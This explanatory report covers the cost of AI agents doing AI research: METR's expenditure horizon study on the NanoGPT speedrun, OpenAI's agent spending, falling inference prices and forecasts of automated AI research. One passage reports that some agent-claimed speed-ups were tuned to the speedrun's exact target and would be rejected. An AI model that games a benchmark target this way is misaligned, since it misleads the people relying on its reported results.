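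This is the worst case, in which nothing from a failed attempt can be reused. If the mistake was in the analysis, the next attempt can reuse the trained models, but if a baseline was badly tuned, it has to repeat at least the baseline runs. An agent that finds its mistakes early therefore saves more than its own running cost.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR published a study that directly compared the costs of AI agents and human researchers. It introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The agent's budget covers both experiments and the cost of running the model.

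METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a set accuracy, but they can change almost everything else. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps.

To estimate what this cost in human labour, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, who remembered spending about 24 hours on each of six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every improvement, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low for the six improvements it could compare. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

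By this estimate, the whole speedrun took 1,650 hours of labour, worth $250,000. That is almost the same as for the example project, although 38 people shared the speedrun work over two years.

METR then gave six AI models the version of the program that held the record in March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. For the same $10,000, people would have achieved about 4%.

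The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and half of GPT-5.5's. He would have rejected some of the others because they were tuned to the speedrun's exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reaches it. METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise. The agents' budgets didn't include this checking (V in the formula).

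The horizons are sensitive to the estimate of human labour:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks its estimate of human effort is more likely too low than too high, because it leaves out earlier published research and time spent thinking. One of the two contributors estimated that he spent about 500 hours thinking over a year in which he made 18 improvements. Spread evenly, those hours would add 28 hours to each improvement and raise the human cost of a 1% speed-up to almost $5,000. The horizons would then lie between those in the last two rows of the table.

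Several other features of the study could have led it to understate what agents can do. METR's setup gave the agents constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more economical setup to cut the cost considerably, but not to help agents find many more improvements. The starting program already contained some changes made by AI, so earlier agents may have found the easiest improvements. METR also tested agents working alone, and a researcher working with an agent might do better than either alone.

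The speedrun results may not apply to AI research in general for other reasons too. METR (2026) had warned in April that models may know relevant ideas from their training data, and that the public record contains only the ideas that worked. The model in the speedrun has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while leading models have far more, and methods that help a small model may not help a large one. The speedrun also favours agents because each test takes less than two minutes.

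Newer models might have much longer horizons. The Decoder notes that the study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and uses 26% fewer steps on average. Both improvements would help in the speedrun, where the agents spent most of their money on unsuccessful experiments.

### Why agents win on small budgets and lose on large ones

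An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily beat a person on a budget of $100,000, even if a company runs it a hundred times. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. Agents pick the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others, so a second run mostly goes after apples that have already been picked. People are slower but can keep picking for much longer.

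Suppose an agent finds a 1.5% speed-up for $1,000 and then nothing more, however much it spends. People would need $3,750 to find the same speed-up, so the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,750. The cheapest plan is to run the agent first and then hand over to people, which saves $2,750 compared with using people alone.

In METR's study, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings, and Opus 4.8 went on adjusting dozens of settings after the last change it kept. The human contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, but the cost of each further 1% cut in training time hardly rose as they halved it. METR doubts that the cost would stay so steady over a wider range.

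The highest expenditure horizon is $3,300, enough to pay for 22 hours of work at $150 an hour. The labour for the example project would cost 68 times as much. If expenditure horizons doubled every 3.6 months, as time horizons have recently done, the highest would reach the project's cost in May 2028. But METR has only one set of measurements, so nobody knows how fast expenditure horizons grow.

The comparison with $225,000 also underestimates the agent if the project consists of many separate problems. A speedrun is a single problem that people have already worked on for two years, whereas a new project still has easy improvements to find in the data pipeline, the training code and the analysis. If the project could be divided into 70 independent jobs that would each cost about $3,200 for people to do, an agent with a horizon of $3,300 could be cheaper for every one. Someone would still have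 to divide the project, combine the results, and make the decisions that affect all the jobs.

METR expects that agents will at some point outperform people at every budget. The expenditure horizon would then no longer exist, much as an agent that recovers from its mistakes quickly enough has no finite time horizon. METR says that if this happened across the work of a leading AI company, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

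### What OpenAI spends on agents

OpenAI's spending shows that a company may pay a lot for agents long before they can work alone. The next table gives the daily cost per researcher at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. The March figure comes from the investor Tunguz, the August figures from OpenAI (2026), the September figures from TechRadar, and the October figures from OpenAI's November report.

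| 2026 | Median researcher | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | not given |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 |

Part of the growth comes from running more agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four at once and over 10% ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The gap between typical and heavy users was already more than tenfold in mid-August. Fortune, which reported the August figures in September, noted that most people used agents sparingly and hesitantly.

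At $150 an hour, a junior researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, and the median researcher's agents now cost twice that. If the three people in the example project used agents at the median rate every working day, they would spend $450,000 in three months. If they used agents as much as the heaviest-using tenth of researchers, they would spend at least $4.3 million. An autonomous agent that spent $23,000 a day would reach the $82,500 limit in less than four days.

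The amounts are list prices, and OpenAI presumably pays less to run the chips. But if OpenAI could sell the same computing power to customers, the list price is closer to the revenue it gives up by using that power itself. The figures also cover work in which people still choose the tasks and correct the results, so they don't show what a completely autonomous project would cost.

OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its headcount.

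If output is proportional to headcount, a team that would rather lose 40% of its people than its agents must think the agents make each remaining person at least 1.67 times as productive. This is a large gain, but much smaller than the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. People may give more cautious answers when they have to imagine losing colleagues.

The answer also gives a rough idea of whether the spending is worthwhile. In a team of three, 40% of the headcount amounts to 600 hours of work over three months. At October's median rate, agents for the remaining 1.8 people would cost about $270,000. So at list prices, the trade pays off only if an hour of a researcher's time is worth at least $450 to OpenAI, which is three times the junior rate. That value is plausible for a company competing to build the best model, but most universities could not justify the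 expense. The calculation combines medians from different questions, and the staff were not spending their own money.

### Why a company might pay more for agents than for people

An hour of a researcher's time can be worth much more to a company than the company pays for it. If the three people in the example could spend their three months on other work worth $1,000 an hour, the company should use that figure in the formula. An attempt by an agent would then be worth up to $550,000, even if the people earned only $150 an hour.

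The gap can persist because people with the right skills are hard to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which anyone could enter, ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speed-up. This suggests that hiring more people at random would add little, though it doesn't show how many people could do research at a leading AI company.

Companies are hiring quickly anyway, but their spending on compute has grown faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on Epoch AI data, that headcount at AI companies has grown by roughly 140% a year (a factor of 2.4) since the release of ChatGPT. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

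At these rates, if Anthropic's headcount grows as fast as the industry's, its compute spending per employee grows by about two-thirds each year. Agents let a company turn some of that money into research without waiting for new staff. The company can start a hundred agents in an afternoon and stop them a week later, whereas a new researcher may take months to hire and needs colleagues' time while learning the job.

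Speed can also justify a higher price. If an agent finishes the example project in two weeks instead of three months, the company can use a successful training recipe two and a half months earlier. For a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a recipe that cuts that cost by 1% saves millions, but it may be worth nothing if it arrives after the training run is over.

However, agents reduce the demand for experts only if checking takes much less of their time than the project would. If each attempt took 200 hours to check, the three researchers could check seven or eight in three months. With a success rate of one half, that gives 3.75 finished projects instead of the one they could do themselves. Only better agents or faster checking would raise this number, not cheaper agents.

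### Compute may become the scarcer input

Those seven or eight attempts would also need seven or eight sets of experiments. If agents make research labour plentiful, the next limit is the chips needed to test their ideas. OpenAI has said that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, as agents became more widespread and more compute was available.

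The staff survey supports the same conclusion. If losing 30% of its compute would harm a team as much as losing 40% of its people, each percent of compute is worth about a third more to the team than each percent of headcount.

By contrast, the two human contributors to the speedrun whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their improvements. One told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Agents with poorer judgement need more trials to find a good idea, so replacing people with them can make chips the scarce resource instead of researchers, even if the research stays the same.

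A chip can't run agents and experiments at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. An October 2026 Epoch AI essay argues that the chips that companies are building could support more agents than the United States has workers.

But OpenAI's use of agents is growing much faster than that. The median researcher's spending rose 62% from September to October, a rate that would increase it more than 300-fold in a year. That growth can't last long, because OpenAI would have to take ever more chips away from its customers and its own training runs. A laboratory will then have to ration agents as it now rations experiments, and how much it will pay for an attempt will depend on what else those chips could do.

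### Do prices fall fast enough?

The cost of an attempt should fall over time, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they took the cheapest model able to reach each score at any given time, and counted both the price per token (a word or part of a word) and how many tokens the model had to generate. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach a certain score on a test of graduate-level science for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

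Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold per year. They attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) reports a much slower decline. For models of equal ability, the listed price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Half of the fall happened in two months when strong new models came out, and the price did not clearly fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not tell whether the price per completed task had risen or fallen.

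The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few people should still choose. When a new model does the same work for a tenth of the price, the cheapest option becomes 90% cheaper, but the market average moves only a little. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token at a given level of ability, ranked against the models of January 2025. It fell by 37% a year for models of at least average ability and by 57% for the top quarter. Both declines are still far smaller than a 13-fold fall, and the rest of the difference may come from newer models needing fewer tokens, or from the choice of tests and years.

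Zhu's result doesn't confirm that the price per task fell, but it isn't evidence that the price didn't fall either. The data include only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from summer 2026, and cover 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level.

None of these studies gives a price for anything like a research project. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains that the "task" in Epoch AI's example is one multiple-choice question. METR (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach it. The price of the example project therefore can't start to fall until agents can complete it.

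The first months-long research projects that AI systems complete on their own may be very expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rises three- to 18-fold each year, because the models are getting bigger and reasoning at greater length. Ord warns that agents become less competitive with people if their costs grow faster than their time horizons. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold a year. At that rate, agents would get cheaper relative to people if the cost of attempting the longest task they can do tripled each year, but more expensive if it rose 18-fold. In the second case, the trend in time horizons would partly reflect higher spending. The figures from Gundlach and colleagues come from fixed tests, so they don't show which of these is happening.

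Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that a high cost may not last, because the cost of any given ability falls quickly once a model has it. Both points can be true, since the first agent able to do a three-month project might cost more than human researchers, and one released a year later might do it for much less.

Suppose the first agent with a 50% success rate costs $1 million per attempt to run. The table shows how long that cost would take to fall to the two limits calculated above, excluding the cost of experiments. In the first row, the cost falls at the rate Emberson and Roodman found for abilities that have just appeared, and this rate slows to 32% per quarter after two years.

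| Fall in the cost of an attempt | Down to $275,000 (people at $500 an hour) | Down to $82,500 (people at $150 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 66% per quarter | 4 months | 7 months |
| 13-fold a year | 6 months | 12 months |
| Fivefold a year | 10 months | 19 months |
| 40% a year | 2.5 years | almost 5 years |

Competition may help keep prices falling. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks in summer 2026. In the two middle rows, a $1 million cost would delay when agents become worth using by six to ten months if a company values its researchers' time at $500 an hour, and by 12 to 19 months if it values that time at $150 an hour.

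Experiments would get cheaper much more slowly than the agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the hardware needed to run a given AI workload becomes only about 1.3 times cheaper per year. If an attempt cost $1 million and experiments made up 80% of that, as in many of METR's runs, the same attempt would still cost about $631,000 after a year in which the agent became 13 times cheaper to run and the experiments 1.3 times cheaper. To get much below that, the agent would have to learn as much from fewer experiments.

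## What dates do forecasters give, and how have their forecasts fared?

Forecasters use their own judgement to weigh evidence like this, and their dates range from 2027 to about 2050. Almost none of these dates are for a project like the example. Most are for harder milestones, so anyone who accepts one should expect agents to complete the example project by then, and probably sooner.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the dates forward in April because agents were getting better at coding faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, and all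 now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi considers that outcome slightly less likely than not and thinks some people are overreacting.

OpenAI's date for an automated AI researcher is a target that it may miss. Clark forecasts AI research without human involvement. Greenblatt and Cotra forecast "parity", the point at which a leading AI company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Both of their dates appear in Redwood Research's essay on easy-to-check software.

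Two sources collect forecasts from larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, covers two kinds of AI. "Weakly general AI" has to pass a set of tests that includes an exam and an old video game. The "first general AI system" also has to assemble a model car, which requires robotics.

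| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Compared with the example project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | Probably harder, but people may supervise |
| May 2026 | Clark | AI research without humans | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Harder |
| Spring 2026 | Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 | Harder |
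| Spring 2026 | Cotra | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | Harder |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Less judgement, far more code |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland | Automated coder | Medians November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | Less judgement, far more code |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Much harder |
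| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 | Much harder |
| November 2026 | thezvi | Superhuman AI researcher | Slightly under 50% in 2027 | Much harder |
| April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | Medians 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 | Much harder |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | Tests a different kind of ability |
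| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Harder, and includes robotics |

The example project is easier than parity, so someone who gives parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028 should give the project at least 30%. Greenblatt would probably put it well above that, because he expects agents with moderately better judgement to do months of work on their own while people still supply the ideas.

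The institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Combined with their median of 2050, this implies a chance of about 40% by 2050. Lifland and colleagues give a similar milestone about the same chance by a date more than 20 years earlier. The institute surveyed its experts half a year before METR's report, which may explain part of the difference. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

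### Why Clark and Greenblatt disagree

Clark says AI researchers spend their time enlarging part of a working system, seeing what breaks, and finding an engineering fix. New ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, are rare. Clark therefore concludes that an AI that could do the engineering could keep improving AI even with few ideas of its own, though more slowly than one with more.

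He supports this with tests of individual research skills. On a test of reproducing a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic's models made a small training program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Other results are weaker. When agents did the final training of small open models, the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers made. A team of mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 open problems, got 13 solutions, and found one of them interesting.

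Clark concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but he doesn't know how much of AI research would remain to be automated. His 60% forecast is a bet partly that automating engineering is enough and partly that larger models will also become more creative. The large gains he cites are on tasks that a computer can score, so they are better evidence that engineering is enough than that models will become more creative.

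Greenblatt agrees with much of this, including that a lot of progress comes from fairly uninteresting research. He is more pessimistic because he thinks judgement improves much more slowly than other abilities. He made a related argument in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* in autumn 2025. He expected AI to need more than a year, and quite possibly a few years, to get from top scores on the easier programming benchmarks to automating all the engineering in an AI company. He also argued that AI could speed up engineering considerably before the overall pace of AI progress changed much.

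METR's findings at Anthropic count against that last point, because AI seems to have sped up progress there well before it could automate research. Greenblatt has admitted that he was wrong about the speed-up, so his median of early 2031 may be out of date. His median is also late because he expected growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years, which could delay the milestone for a long time if AI research isn't automated soon.

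The difference between the two men's milestones doesn't explain the gap between their forecasts. Under parity, human researchers may still contribute. But Greenblatt gave only a 26% chance, less than half of Clark's figure, to full automation by the end of 2028, where firing all the human researchers would slow progress by about 5%. Clark's milestone is easier in one respect, because it only requires an AI that could plausibly build its successor, however slowly.

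Reliability also matters more in Greenblatt's forecast than in Clark's. Greenblatt expected agents at the end of 2026 to have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easy-to-check software tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. Clark discusses small errors that build up over many generations of AI, but as a danger once AI is building AI.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threefold reduction is 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace, so some of the change came from a lower requirement rather than from faster progress.

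Since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, the group added a method in August based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. With those estimates, the automated coder would arrive in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028.

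The forecast date depends heavily on today's uplift. It would be May 2029 with an uplift of 1.2, the highest value METR had found in a study of programmers, and September 2027 with an uplift of 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in April. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees may have overestimated theirs.

The three forecasters' full estimates, which also used METR's horizons and company revenue, still differed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by April 2030, and Lifland by October 2070. They differed much less on the earliest plausible dates. Kokotajlo and Halstead gave a 10% chance by January 2027, and Lifland by June 2027.

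METR's report then changed the group's view. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. (METR's figure of two includes other causes.) Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

The group's main model simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027 in the simulations where AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The median moved later when the group also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

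Simpler methods gave later dates. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads gave late 2027, and extrapolating from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

These methods agree closely, but they aren't independent, because most rely on METR's report or on data from Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if progress at Anthropic were as little as 1.3 times as fast as before. AI's contribution would then be only about 1.2-fold, no more than the group's own figure for May.

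Another problem with the February date is that in the typical simulation the group kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's tests and the accounts of OpenAI's researchers suggest that it did not. If it didn't, either AI can speed up research a lot despite poor judgement, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. In the first case, the speed-up is real but is weaker evidence of when agents will be able to complete the example project alone.

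### What AI researchers said in interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven were research scientists at xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four had previously worked at such companies. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and the remaining five worked for other companies or non-profits.

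Seventeen researchers described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs the whole research process. Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly thought that gradual improvements would be enough. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new concepts, though one professor saw nothing to prevent AI from doing a PhD student's work.

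Each group had reasons to trust its own view. People at AI companies had seen rapid progress first-hand and watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics remembered decades of unfulfilled promises about AI, and some said their field rewards scepticism. Each group also had a bias. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and those companies have to impress investors. Academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being seen as cranks.

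Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty lay in recognising which ideas are good, since an AI can easily produce many. One PhD student pointed out that even experts often can't tell which idea will change the field.

Of the 20 who gave a clear view on releases, half expected companies to reserve research-capable AI for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reasons for keeping it internal were to stay ahead of competitors and to save scarce computing power. If companies do this, outsiders may not learn that agents can complete the example project until some time after one first does.

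The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The contrast between companies and universities is based mainly on 16 people. The first author alone grouped the answers into themes, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

The interviews also took place a year before the latest models came out. Participants in four of them expected agents to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. A year later, GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours on METR's tasks, but agents could not yet handle research projects of that length. OpenAI's agents still failed most half-day tasks without help.

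### How earlier forecasts have fared

The next table compares forecasts with what had happened by November 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (likely range 15 to 40) | January 2026 | About 40 hours by September |
| Cotra: over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | March 2026 | About 80 hours if the trend holds |
| Greenblatt, from METR's trend: 50% horizon of 16 hours and 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Reached in April 2026 |
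| Greenblatt: agents usually complete a full day's engineering task inside AI companies by early 2027 | Autumn 2025 | 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI in October |
| OpenAI: automated research intern by September 2026 | 2025 | Reached on time, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 2025 | Not reached in time, according to Greenblatt |

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that METR's long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, which she raised because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months.

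Her correction may turn out to be too large. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, and progress since then, though fast, has been too slow to reach 100 hours by the end of December. METR has also changed its tasks since she made the two forecasts, so neither comparison is exact.

The best-known forecast is the scenario *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team aimed to write a concrete scenario that they believed was realistic. People often misread it as saying that they expected everything to happen on schedule. Kokotajlo later wrote on X that the authors had expected later dates even when they published the scenario, and that his own forecast was by then "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

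The authors later compared their scenario with events and gave it an overall grade of 65%. Second Thoughts objected that the grade mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. By the authors' own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what they had predicted. One author replied that AI companies' revenue, which they had scored at 80%, had since passed the scenario's figure.

In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between June 2027 and February 2028. In November, they put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. This acceleration went from the forecast's weakest point to its strongest within the year, largely because METR's investigation provided better evidence than the earlier guesses.

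Lifland's own forecasts have moved in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* shows that his median for AGI moved from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, METR's report led him to move his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. He has good reasons to follow the evidence, but changes this large suggest that another surprising report could shift his forecasts by years again.

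Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts were closer but also underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

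In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is making a similar error and substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI progress, but as a group they overestimated it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Its author doesn't think forecasters should change their views much as a result.

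Several forecasts underestimated progress for the same reason. Cotra and Greenblatt both started from METR's long-run trend, which included years of slower progress. Their errors are therefore closer to one shared surprise than to independent evidence that forecasts always underestimate progress. If progress now slows, forecasters who have switched to the faster trend will all overestimate it.

### Why benchmark forecasts may not carry over to projects

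The benchmark trend Greenblatt cited in autumn 2025 was about eight months too slow. His forecast for real engineering, made the same autumn, may turn out slightly too fast, because the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work will not reach eight hours until July 2027 if it continues to double every five months from 2.2 hours in October 2026.

This check has a weakness, because Greenblatt meant engineers who were new to the task. If OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take its own experienced researchers, its agents may already have met his standard.

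The choice of measure matters even more for Anthropic's forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt put the chance of this at 6%. By his estimate, the forecast would require that by September 2026 agents complete most engineering tasks that take people many months, and that research engineers work about five times as fast as without AI.

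OpenAI's records are far from meeting the first condition. Anthropic's informal staff polls would meet the second, though METR gives them little weight. AI might also help people work much faster without being able to finish long tasks alone, so a forecast could be right about productivity but wrong about the example project.

Forecasters can also agree on future benchmark scores and still disagree by many years about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected it before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But Epoch AI notes that some people expect human-level AI later only because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

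How much a wrong benchmark forecast should change a forecast about whole research projects therefore depends on why it was wrong. Suppose an expert expected AI to reach the top score on a benchmark in two years, and to need another ten years before it could do whole projects. But AI reaches the top score in one year. If the benchmark was simply easier than the expert thought, AI should still be able to do whole projects 12 years after the forecast. If AI is improving at everything twice as fast as the expert expected, it should take only six. The expert can't tell from the benchmark result alone which explanation is right.

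Forecasters get frequent feedback on their benchmark forecasts, because new models come out every few months, but they have had almost none on their forecasts about whole research projects. Anthropic's forecast will be one of the first of these to reach its date. Greenblatt would count it as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do nearly all AI research without human help.
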